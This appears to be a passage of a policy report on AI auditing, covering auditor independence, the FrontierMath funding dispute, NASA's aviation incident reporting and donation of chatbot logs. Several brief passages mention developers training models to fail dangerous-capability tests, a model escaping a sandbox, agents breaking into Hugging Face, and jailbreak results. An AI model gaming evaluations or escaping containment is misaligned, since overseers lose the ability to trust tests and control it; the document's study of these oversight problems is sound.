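Auditors can discourage companies from refusing access even when no law requires them to grant it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. It also recommends putting a company's objections on the record, so that readers can see what it tried to change.

### Public bodies or private firms?

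The argument for public auditors is that they don't compete for developers' business. With the right laws, they could also demand access and punish companies that refused. But much of the testing by government institutes is currently voluntary for developers, so the institutes may need developers' goodwill almost as much as METR does.

The usual objection is that governments are slow and can't match private salaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this argument and cites Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. A regulator without its own experts can end up accepting whatever the company tells it.

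But private evaluators don't always have more capacity. The same paper estimates that the British institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo between 15 and 20. The American government institute had far less than the British one. The private sector's advantage is more its potential to grow, since accounting, law and cybersecurity firms could move into AI auditing if there were enough paying customers. Those customers would mostly be the developers, who would again be choosing and paying their own auditors.

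Private auditing also spreads power. If a government were the only auditor, it could be lenient with a favoured national company or use an audit to punish a disfavoured one, and nobody else would have the access needed to contradict it. Having several private auditors would make that harder, if they didn't all depend on the same few clients.

*Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors under public supervision. Financial auditing already works this way in the US, where Congress created an oversight board for auditors after Enron. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking, so supervision helps but does not solve the problem.

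In Gujarat, the court brought in private auditors because it thought public inspection was failing, but they produced false reports. In the system that worked better, private firms took the measurements, an outside body chose and paid them, engineering colleges re-checked their work, and the regulator punished polluters. The experiment didn't compare public auditors with private ones, but it suggests that who does the measuring matters less than who controls whether the auditor gets more work.

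### The proposal for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (July 2026) proposes tiered certificates awarded by institutions with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. The lowest tier would use evidence that many developers already produce, such as test results and incident records, and higher tiers would require stronger evidence that a system benefits people. Certificates would be voluntary, but customers could make them hard to avoid. SOC 2, a data-security standard, spread this way when large companies began to require it from suppliers.

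One objection is that only the law has the authority and power to control developers. The proposal's answer is that legislation is slow, and certificates can help buyers and regulators while it catches up. Under the proposal, the law sets the minimum, technical standards spell out the details, and certifiers check compliance. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify whether AI systems meet goals set by the state.

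The proposal acknowledges that the industry could capture the certifiers. It recommends that certifiers be governed in the public interest, disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and be subject to independent oversight, with regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent results. These safeguards are sensible, but they don't specify who would choose and pay the certifier for each job. If developers did, they could still look for the most lenient one.

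Consistency is also a weak test, because certifiers can agree with one another and all be too lenient. Gujarat's auditors would probably have done well on it under the old system, since so many of them reported readings just below the limit. The engineering colleges caught them by remeasuring at the factories. A certification scheme could similarly have a separate team repeat a random fifth of each certifier's tests, with the same access to the model and without telling the certifier in advance which ones.

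## When will experts and organisations share test data or incident reports?

Evaluators depend on experts to write test questions and on companies to report accidents they could have kept quiet. Experts and organisations seem more willing to share this material when they know who will receive it and when the recipient can't easily use it against them. But the evidence comes from a few real cases without comparison groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the sharing came from trust.

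### Who owned FrontierMath?

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 leading mathematicians wrote the problems and signed agreements to keep them confidential. Secrecy would stop models from memorising the answers.

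On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2% on Epoch's test. No earlier model had scored above 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI had paid for the test.

Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that a month later, a contractor for Epoch complained online that most of the mathematicians had believed only Epoch would use their problems. The contractor called the communication "non-transparent" and thought people should hear about "the potential of their work being used for capabilities", meaning to make AI more powerful, before agreeing to help. Some contributors might not have wanted their work used this way.

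Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but not to a holdout set for independent checks.

Epoch AI then gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the statements.

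This account differs from the first. Epoch now said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity. But in that case, Epoch could have told the mathematicians most of what they needed to know, and it put too much blame on the contract in its first explanation.

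Besiroglu had also described the holdout set as if it already existed. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the set was still being developed, and the fuller account confirmed this. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout problems. So nobody outside OpenAI had checked its record score this way when the company announced it.

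### What a holdout set can fix

The most obvious worry is that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to do so, but only verbally. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, though outsiders would still have struggled to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

A holdout set makes this kind of cheating easier to detect. Suppose a model solves 63 of the 250 problems whose solutions the developer has, or about 25%. If the other 50 are equally hard and the model has no unfair advantage, it should solve 12 or 13 of them. Bad luck could easily reduce that to 8 or 9, so only a score of about 6 or fewer would be clear evidence that something was wrong. A set of 50 would expose a model that had memorised a lot of answers, but it could miss one that had memorised a few. OpenAI would also have the holdout problems, though not their solutions, and a skilled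 mathematician could solve some of them.

A developer can also use a test to guide its research without training on it. Its engineers could run FrontierMath on ten versions of a model, keep the one with the highest score and repeat the process. If that version really is better at mathematics, it will also do better on the holdout set, so the results won't reveal how the test was used. This is fine for readers who only want an accurate score, but it won't reassure contributors who didn't want to help OpenAI build stronger models.

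An OpenAI researcher later wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check that, and the statement covers only those two models. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access when training o3 but had received no reply when he published. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus told *Fortune* that people should not take OpenAI seriously unless it explained how it had used the material.

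Secrecy about the funder also denied the mathematicians the chance to refuse or to ask for more money, and a holdout set cannot repair that harm. The experiments on funding disclosure measured whether readers believed a finding less, but the mathematicians were contributors who had already handed over their work.

OpenAI's rivals had their own reason to object, because OpenAI could run the test whenever it liked while they had to rely on Epoch AI. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give anyone else the questions and answers. Comparing every model on the holdout problems would be fairer, since no developer has those solutions, but OpenAI would still be the only developer with the questions.

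### From mathematics to safety tests

Developers want high scores on FrontierMath, but they may prefer low scores on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could get a low score by training the model to refuse or fail those particular questions while leaving the underlying skill intact. A holdout set would help here too, but the warning sign would be a higher score on the questions the developer hadn't seen.

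Steering is also less clearly bad, because people who write safety tests generally want developers to use the results to make their models safer. The danger is that a developer will keep adjusting a model until it passes a familiar test, without fixing the problem the test was meant to find.

Experts who write questions about dangerous skills probably have more reason than the mathematicians to ask where their work will end up, because a set of expert virology questions with worked answers could help teach a model virology.

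We can learn less from the dispute about how much experts trust developers. Many of the mathematicians didn't know that OpenAI was involved, so their participation shows at most that they trusted Epoch. Nobody seems to have counted how many would have refused if they had known, or how many refused to work with Epoch afterwards.

### How test makers have changed their methods

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. It kept working for OpenAI, which had already commissioned another set of even harder problems. The new policy lets experts make an informed choice, but a sponsor can still own the questions.

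Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a newer benchmark that has no secret answers to protect, because its 68 problems, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, were unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, so nobody has to trust a human grader. Each problem loses its protection against leaked answers once someone publishes a solution, and developers can still use the benchmark to steer their research.

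First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, keeps its problems secret only briefly. From October 2 to 5, it tested five AI systems on ten problems, giving each system 24 hours and no human input. Thirty experts then graded the anonymised answers. On October 14, the project published everything, including the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the costs.

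Anyone can now check the grading, and a developer that trains on the problems gains nothing in the next round. But the organisers need new problems and dozens of experts each time, and ten problems give only a rough score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 40% to 90%. The approach could still work for some safety tests, as long as the questions aren't dangerous to publish.

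In October 2026, Epoch also announced an initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These audits would help contributors most if they covered who owns each benchmark and who has seen the answers.

### Why pilots send their reports to NASA

Incident reports are harder to get than test questions because the people who have them may be at fault for the incidents. The US aviation industry has been working on this problem for over fifty years.

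On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. That crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

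In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces US aviation rules, started a voluntary reporting programme that got few reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this partly to distrust. Pilots and others had helped the FAA with an earlier study of near-collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. Most aviation organisations opposed the new programme, and people were reluctant to confess to an agency that could punish them.

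The FAA then asked NASA to run the system, because NASA had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Aviation groups agreed to recommend it to their members after obtaining some changes, including the removal of airlines' names and aircraft models from the database.

In the original system, someone who reported a mistake put their name on a detachable strip at the top of the form. NASA's staff first checked for reports of accidents and crimes, which they passed to the authorities with the name attached. For any other report, an analyst could telephone the person to ask what had happened before returning the strip and removing any other identifying details. A fully anonymous system would not have allowed that phone call. By 1979 NASA had received more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

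The returned strip is also proof that the person filed a report, which they may need to avoid punishment. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the FAA's conditions. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
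- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

Some of the reports led directly to changes. Eisenbraun describes a case in which a controller cleared a pilot near Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet, although the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. Billings, one of the system's founders, reported that NASA issued 130 such alerts in the first three months. It received responses to 108 of them, and action was under way on 70.

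### Was it trust in NASA or freedom from punishment?

Nobody randomly assigned pilots to different reporting systems, but the rules changed several times, and not always in the same way.

| Period | What changed | What stayed the same | Number of reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–71 | The FAA withdrew immunity from a scheme for reporting near misses | The FAA ran the scheme | Fell so far that the FAA abandoned the scheme |
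| 1976 | NASA took over reporting, and aviation groups gave their support | The FAA appears to have offered limited immunity both before and after | Rose about tenfold |
| 1979 | The FAA limited immunity to the person who filed the report, and only if they had no earlier violation | NASA ran the system and kept names confidential | No obvious fall |

The first change suggests that immunity matters, and the second suggests that people also care who receives the report. The tenfold rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure comes from congressional testimony by people who wanted to keep the system. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also began recommending the system around the same time, so a pilot may have filed a report because the union said it was safe, without having any opinion of NASA.

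The result for 1979 comes from comparing two sources. By Eisenbraun's figures, NASA had received 16,000 reports by March of that year, or about 450 a month. Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, put the running total at more than 25,000 in the second half of 1980, so reports kept arriving at roughly the same rate. But under the new rules, everyone involved in an incident had to file their own report to be protected, so the same number of reports could have covered fewer incidents.

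Using the number of reports to measure trust also has a deeper problem. In the 1995 model, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. Immunity makes a pilot less vulnerable, so it can increase reporting without increasing trust. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, complained that one airline had handed out blank forms and told its pilots to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. A pilot who did this may have been filing because they distrusted the FAA. They still had to trust NASA not to pass on their name, but that required much less trust.

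Recent totals don't settle the question either. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of over 2.3 million reports, with more than 10,000 now arriving in a typical month. Some of the growth is probably because reporting has become more convenient. According to FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*, 262 operators now run 767 reporting programmes of their own, and NASA receives some of its reports electronically through such programmes.

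The mix of reporters has also changed. In the early years, pilots and air traffic controllers sent roughly equal numbers of reports. In February 2026, controllers sent 266 of 8,846, or 3%. They may have other places to report, so their smaller share doesn't necessarily mean they lost faith in NASA.

### What the protection costs

Immunity lets some people escape punishment. Bond told Congress that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. By those figures, about one case in four was blocked. He also said that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

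The system's defenders replied that only about 3% of reports related to enforcement. John Burton, the congressman who chaired the hearings, found that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't check with NASA within the required 45 days, an administrative problem the FAA could fix. The two sides were partly arguing about what the reports were for. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), on errors in healthcare, explains that a reporting system can hold people accountable or help them learn. It is hard for a voluntary system to do both, because people who expect punishment will keep quiet.

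NASA doesn't press anyone to fix the problems it finds. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that this protects NASA's neutrality, since even a slight appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. NASA (2017) states that the regulator, the FAA, reimburses it for running the reporting system, but that NASA pays for the director to protect the system's independence. This arrangement differs from a developer paying its own auditor because the FAA can't see who filed the reports.

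The reports also can't show how common a problem is, and NASA warns against treating them as a representative sample, because people choose whether to report. NASA can't count the accidents the system has prevented either. Most of this evidence comes from NASA or other supporters of the system, who have an interest in its reputation, but the long-term participation of pilots and airlines is a good sign that they find it useful.

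### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Competing companies can cooperate on safety tests without an intermediary like NASA. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four of the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

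In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions, which avoided many mistakes but made them less useful. They were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please users, in every model except o3.

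OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that Claude had beaten its best model on a test, so readers can trust that result a little more. But OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in the exercise, and each was about to publish results on the other's models. A very harsh report could have led to one in return or ended the cooperation.

The scores aren't a good basis for ranking the models. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't aiming for "apples-to-apples comparisons", partly because each company knew its own models much better. In one test, OpenAI took attacks that people had found by probing particular OpenAI models and replayed them on Claude. Claude may have done well partly because nobody had designed the attacks to exploit its weaknesses.

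The exercise required less trust than it might seem, because both companies tested models that were already public, and OpenAI reached Claude through an interface open to any customer. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out in August, so bad news about its older models would have done less damage. The most sensitive material the companies shared may have been the tests themselves, since a company can't test a rival's model without sending it the questions.

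Rivals can therefore share some safety work when the risk is low. They may not let each other test an unreleased model or read internal incident logs, as an outside evaluator sometimes can. The two companies volunteered, and their reports don't show whether other developers had declined to take part.

### Could AI developers report incidents the way pilots do?

Developers already share information about some incidents. Anthropic publicly disclosed that its model got out of a sandbox during outside testing, and OpenAI let investigators examine its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In both cases, another organisation already knew that something had happened, so these examples don't show how often a company reports an incident that nobody else has noticed.

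In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could prevent a repeat of what happened between United and TWA, at least among the members. But NASA points out that in a closed reporting system, an organisation may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor, and people outside the system can't learn from the reports.

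A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. A separate office, the attorney general's, enforces the law. This is a little like the division between NASA and the FAA in aviation reporting, but both California offices belong to the same state government, and the law doesn't offer companies the kind of immunity that pilots get.

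A legal duty works best for serious incidents that are hard to hide. It is less likely to reveal near misses, such as a dangerous action that an engineer stopped in time, because the company may be the only one that knows about them. Companies may also worry about lawsuits, which the Institute of Medicine describes as a substantial deterrent to reporting in medicine. When the US Department of Veterans Affairs worked with NASA on a version of the ASRS for its hospitals, a federal law already protected the reports from use in court.

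Giving AI companies the same protection would be controversial, since it could stop people they had harmed from getting evidence. One compromise would be to exclude accidents, as the aviation rules do. An AI scheme could protect a developer that reported an agent trying to break out of a sandbox, but not one whose agents had broken into another company's systems.

Whether a scheme is for companies or their employees also matters. The Aviation Safety Reporting System gets most of its reports from individuals, who worry about losing their licences. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to worry about being fired or breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator's promise not to fine the company wouldn't help with either.

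Anonymity would also be harder to provide. The United States has many pilots, and NASA could remove the airline and aircraft model from a report and still leave it useful. There are only a few leading AI developers, and an incident report would be of little use without details of what the model was, what it was doing and how it got past the safeguards. With those details, people in the industry could often guess which company the report came from. A neutral body could keep the full report private and publish only the flaw and how to fix it, but outsiders would then have to trust that body's summary.

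## When will members of the public donate their own records?

Many people say they would give personal records to a university or a non-profit, but far fewer share their conversations with a chatbot. In two experiments, about nine in ten people agreed to donate when the recipient was a non-profit or a public-interest project and the request was simple. When researchers asked users of the chatbot service Character.AI for their chats, about one in five sent them. Much of the other evidence concerns medical records, and none of these studies asked people to donate to an AI developer's auditor.

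### Why auditors want real conversations

Short invented test prompts may miss faults that appear only in long conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a safety test from the chats of 18 people who reported delusional episodes while using chatbots. They replayed parts of these conversations to newer models and scored each model's next reply. In one comparison, when the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time after the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation.

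They published the short extracts but kept the longer ones private because they couldn't reliably remove every identifying detail from so much text. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the part of the test that showed the effect of long conversations.

Chat records can also reveal things that people leave out of surveys. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed workers on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. But the ChatGPT histories donated by 408 workers showed that 68% of them had done so.

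These 408 people all used ChatGPT at least weekly, so their figure should be higher, but about 63% of the surveyed workers were weekly users too. If 68% of those weekly users had used AI on a study, the overall survey figure would be at least 43%. Some surveyed workers may have lied, and others may have forgotten, since the donors had used AI on only 1% of their submissions.

A donor takes a personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. In Europe, people have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) asked users to request their files and pass them on. Such a file can include a name, a phone number and uploaded images as well as the conversations.

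Researchers can reduce the risk to donors by collecting less. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Dona that removes the text of messages on the donor's own device and keeps details such as their timing and length. Those details are enough to study how often people talk to each other. But an audit of what a model says, such as whether a chatbot encouraged a delusion, needs the text, which is the most sensitive part of the record.

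### Do privacy promises and audits persuade people?

Wang, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, asked 494 Americans to imagine that an organisation wanted their medical record to help it develop a treatment. They told each participant, at random, that the organisation was either for-profit or non-profit. Most participants also read one of four privacy guarantees, and some of these participants read that experts, or anyone who wished, could audit the guarantee.

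When no guarantee was mentioned, 89% of participants were willing to donate to a non-profit. That group had only about 20 people, so the true figure could be from roughly 70% to 97%. In the equivalent group asked about a for-profit organisation, willingness was about nine points lower. Across the whole experiment, the odds that someone would donate were 62% lower if the recipient was for-profit.

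The guarantees did change what people expected. Without a guarantee, 26% to 37% of participants expected a for-profit recipient to provide any given protection, while for most protections 43% to 76% expected a non-profit to provide it. The table shows what people expected after reading a guarantee that didn't mention an audit.

| Guarantee | Expected a for-profit recipient to keep it | Expected a non-profit recipient to keep it |
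|---|---|---|
| Removes anything that identifies the donor | 68% | 67% |
| Lets only the relevant scientists read the data | 58% | 42% |
| Deletes the data after a set time | 67% | 100% |
| Uses the data only for the stated purpose | 74% | 84% |

A sentence or two was enough to bring for-profit organisations close to non-profits on most of these measures. Wang and colleagues warn that this leaves room for "privacy washing", in which a company makes vague or exaggerated promises to get data. Such promises are another case of cheap talk.

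People who expected more protection were more willing to donate, but reading a guarantee had no clear direct effect on willingness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the guarantees work indirectly, by raising expectations. Alternatively, trusting people may be more likely both to expect protection and to agree to requests, in which case raising expectations might not increase donations much.

Of the 454 people who read a guarantee, 310 (68%) were willing to donate, a smaller share than in the groups that did not read one. Mentioning privacy may have reminded people of dangers they hadn't been thinking about. But the comparison groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

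Audit statements did little to make people more willing to donate, although audits often increase people's confidence in a company or an election result. An audit statement helped only when a for-profit recipient promised to use the data solely for the stated purpose. This one positive result is weak evidence, because the study tested 16 combinations of recipient, guarantee and audit, each with about 20 people.

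The expert audits in the experiment also had an obvious flaw because the recipient appointed the auditors itself. One participant called these audits "only partly reassuring" for that reason. In the other version, anyone could check the system, but few donors would know how. The experiment can't show how people would respond to an auditor that the recipient had no power to choose.

Participants worried most that hackers would steal the data, and even a better auditor might not have eased that worry. An audit can confirm that a company deletes records on time, but it can't rule out a breach before then.

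Participants may have trusted non-profits too much. Wang and colleagues mention a non-profit mental health helpline that shared its data with a commercial organisation, which caused a public outcry. A non-profit AI evaluator would probably start with the same trust, and could lose it by sharing data in the same way.

### The Swiss ballot chatbot

In early 2026, Wildemann and Ambach had 205 Swiss residents ask a chatbot at least two questions about upcoming national votes (*Trust by Context, Not by Design*, 2026). The participants then decided whether to donate the conversation, without their names, to help train an open-source Swiss model. Such questions can be sensitive because they may reveal someone's political views.

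Some participants saw a label, modelled on food nutrition labels, that summarised where the model came from and how the project protected privacy. Others had to fill in a dashboard before deciding whether to donate. In it, they chose how much of the conversation to share, for what purpose, and where and for how long the project could store it.

| What participants saw | Number of people | Agreed to donate |
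|---|---|---|
| A short text only | 50 | 90.0% |
| The label | 53 | 90.6% |
| The dashboard | 45 | 93.3% |
| Both | 57 | 93.0% |

Overall, 91.7% agreed, and neither the label nor the dashboard made a clear difference. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the rate was already so high that it had little room to rise. If half of the people who would otherwise refuse agreed because of the dashboard, the rate would rise only from 90% to 95%. An experiment with about 100 people in each group would fail to detect a difference of that size more often than not.

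Wildemann and Ambach think a further statistical test shows that the label and dashboard had no effect. That seems too strong, because their estimate for the dashboard is compatible with a fall in donations to about 83% or a rise to about 97%. The results are good evidence against a large effect, but a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

The label also didn't make people feel noticeably better informed, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether real transparency would help. The dashboard did make people feel more in control. Of those who had it, 68% limited their data to academic research, which ruled out commercial use, 69% wanted it to stay on Swiss or European servers, and 60% wanted the project to delete it once the research was finished. The 91.7% figure therefore doesn't show that Swiss people were happy to share their chats with anyone.

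Wildemann and Ambach attribute the 92% donation rate largely to trust in a non-commercial Swiss project with a public purpose. That is plausible, and some participants wrote that they wanted to support research or democracy. But every participant was asked to donate to the same project, so we can't tell how many would have donated to one they distrusted. The rate might have been just as high, because the request took one click or because the questions seemed harmless. About one in six of those who explained their decision said the data wasn't personal.

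To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to name a different recipient to some participants, as Wang and colleagues did.

During the experiment, participants didn't know that the donation was simulated and that nobody would store their chats, so their decisions are more informative than answers to a hypothetical request. About half the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, and they may have been more willing to donate. However, people from a commercial survey panel donated at a similar rate of 92.9%.

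### Universities, governments and companies

Surveys covering several recipients give a better idea of how much the recipient matters, although they record only what people say they would do. The German figures in the table come from *Sharing health data for research purposes*, which covers 1,308 people, and from a telephone survey of 1,004 people by Kühnel and Wilke (2025), in *Health data sharing in Germany*. The British figures come from *Understanding Public Attitudes and Willingness to Share Commercial Data for Health Research* and concern records such as shopping and social media use, which are a little closer to chat logs than health records are. For the United States, *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* reviews the 2015 survey, and *Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reviews the 2020 survey.

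| Survey | Would share with researchers | Would share with government | Would share with companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2022 | 91% (German universities) | 86% (health research agencies) | about 30% (drug companies) |
| Germany, 2023 | 43% (public institutes), 29% (private institutes) | Not asked | 66% were unwilling to share with technology companies |
| UK, 2020 | 61% | 61% | 43% (private organisations) |
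| US, 2015 | 71% (academics) | 79% (National Institutes of Health), 44% (other agencies) | 52% (drug companies) |
| US, 2020 | 35% | 12% | 22% (drug companies), 11% (technology companies) |

Survey percentages vary too much to predict how many people would donate. In one German survey, 91% of respondents said they would share with German universities. In another, eighteen months later, 43% said they would share with public research institutes. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much. The first survey asked people which organisations they would give access to, while the second asked them to rate each one on a five-point scale, so hesitant people could choose the middle.

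The ranking of recipients is steadier. Companies rank below academic or public researchers in every survey, and technology companies rank especially low in the surveys that asked about them. Governments are harder to rank. Britons were as willing to share with their government as with universities, while Americans in 2020 ranked theirs almost level with technology companies. But in 2015 Americans rated the National Institutes of Health above academics, so a particular agency can do much better than government in general. A public AI institute might receive many donated records in one country and very few in another.

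The recipient's nationality matters too. In the 2022 German survey, support was 91% for German universities but about 50% for universities worldwide. An American evaluator that wanted German users' conversations might get more of them by working with a German partner.

These surveys' findings don't fully apply to AI developers, because a developer already has its users' chats. A user asked to donate them to an auditor is deciding whether to let a second organisation read them. A user who distrusts the developer could refuse if the developer were paying the auditor, or agree if they wanted somebody to investigate the company.

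### What happens when researchers ask for real chats

The Character.AI study gives the clearest donation rate for chatbot conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users and offered an extra $20 to those who shared their chats, which required installing a browser extension and downloading their files. Of those surveyed, 237 (21%) shared a total of 464,687 messages.

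Some people will evidently let university researchers read very private conversations, at least when they are paid $20. About 80% of the donated sessions included requests for emotional or social support, 68% included romantic or intimate role-play, and 31% involved illicit or taboo scenarios.

The effort involved probably explains much of the difference between 21% and the Swiss 92%. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Keusch and others of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% said they were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27% of the whole group. People who trusted researchers more were more willing to donate and more likely to finish. Some of the willing people who didn't finish may have changed their minds about privacy, and others may have given up on the download.

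Low participation is a problem for an audit mainly if donors differ from everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 users (5%) have had a seriously harmful conversation, and that 21% of the other users donate. If most of the harmed users are too embarrassed to donate and only 10% do, about 2% of donors will have had such a conversation. If anger at the company leads 60% of the harmed users to donate, about 13% of donors will.

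Donors can also choose what to leave out. The Character.AI users decided which conversations to share, so even knowing exactly who donated wouldn't show what they had withheld. Zhang and colleagues adjusted some of their results with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can account only for differences that the survey measured. Giving donors more control is fairer to them and may be right, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret.

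The order of requests can help with this. The workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study had donated their ChatGPT histories months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, so they had little reason to hide chats that showed them using AI on paid studies. Of 767 people who had donated a chat history, 425 (55%) later shared their Prolific records. Those who refused used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed, which is mildly reassuring. But all 767 had already donated once, so the comparison can't show how donors differ from people who never donate.

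Selection bias matters much less when an auditor only wants to know whether a fault exists. The conversations in *DelusionEval* came from the project described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many belonged to a support group for such users, and journalists referred others. The Human Line Project, a non-profit, removed identifying details from some of the logs before the researchers saw them, a little as NASA does with pilots' reports.

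The records of 19 volunteers are enough to show that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions, and they provide test material for newer models. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the volunteers came forward after being harmed. Their participation also suggests that people with a grievance may be among the most willing to share, though no study here has tested that directly.

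### Why people share with organisations they distrust

People who distrust AI companies may still share data with them. People often say they worry about privacy but give their details to online services anyway, a pattern researchers call the "privacy paradox". Wildemann and Ambach describe two of the usual explanations: people tend to care more about an immediate reward than a possible future harm, and they rarely study what they are agreeing to. They cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days.

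Medical research has a similar gap between trust and participation. Besley and colleagues noted that conflicts of interest don't seem to put many patients off trials. Duke Health reported on a study of 3,623 people in which a third said that financial disclosures made them trust the researcher or the institution less, but the disclosures did not deter participation.

In a smaller experiment with 470 heart patients, the patients' existing trust in medical research seemed to matter more to their decision than the disclosure of financial ties did, according to Duke Health. But they were less willing to take part if the researcher had an ownership stake than if the research institution received a payment for each patient.

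Who funds a study can also noticeably affect people's willingness to take part. Gayet-Ageron, Rudaz and Perneger (2020), in *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research*, sent descriptions of an invented drug trial to former patients of Geneva's university hospitals, randomly varying who was paying for it. Public funding multiplied the odds of greater willingness by 1.38, compared with funding from a drug company (95% interval 1.12 to 1.71). Since about 45% of patients overall said they would take part, that is roughly the difference between 41% with company funding and 49% with public funding, which wouldn't ruin most trials but isn't negligible.

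The heart patients and the Geneva patients were responding to hypothetical trials, so these results relate distrust to intentions rather than behaviour. The Facebook study suggests that intentions can be a poor predictor of behaviour. Only 44% of the Geneva patients returned the questionnaire, and people who answer a hospital's survey about research are probably keener on research than those who don't.

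Patients may also put up with a conflict of interest for reasons that don't apply to chat logs. They may hope a trial will give them a better treatment, whereas people who donate conversations to an audit get little in return. Distrust could therefore matter more for chat logs. But a drug trial can endanger someone's health, which most people would consider a bigger risk than a stranger reading their chats.

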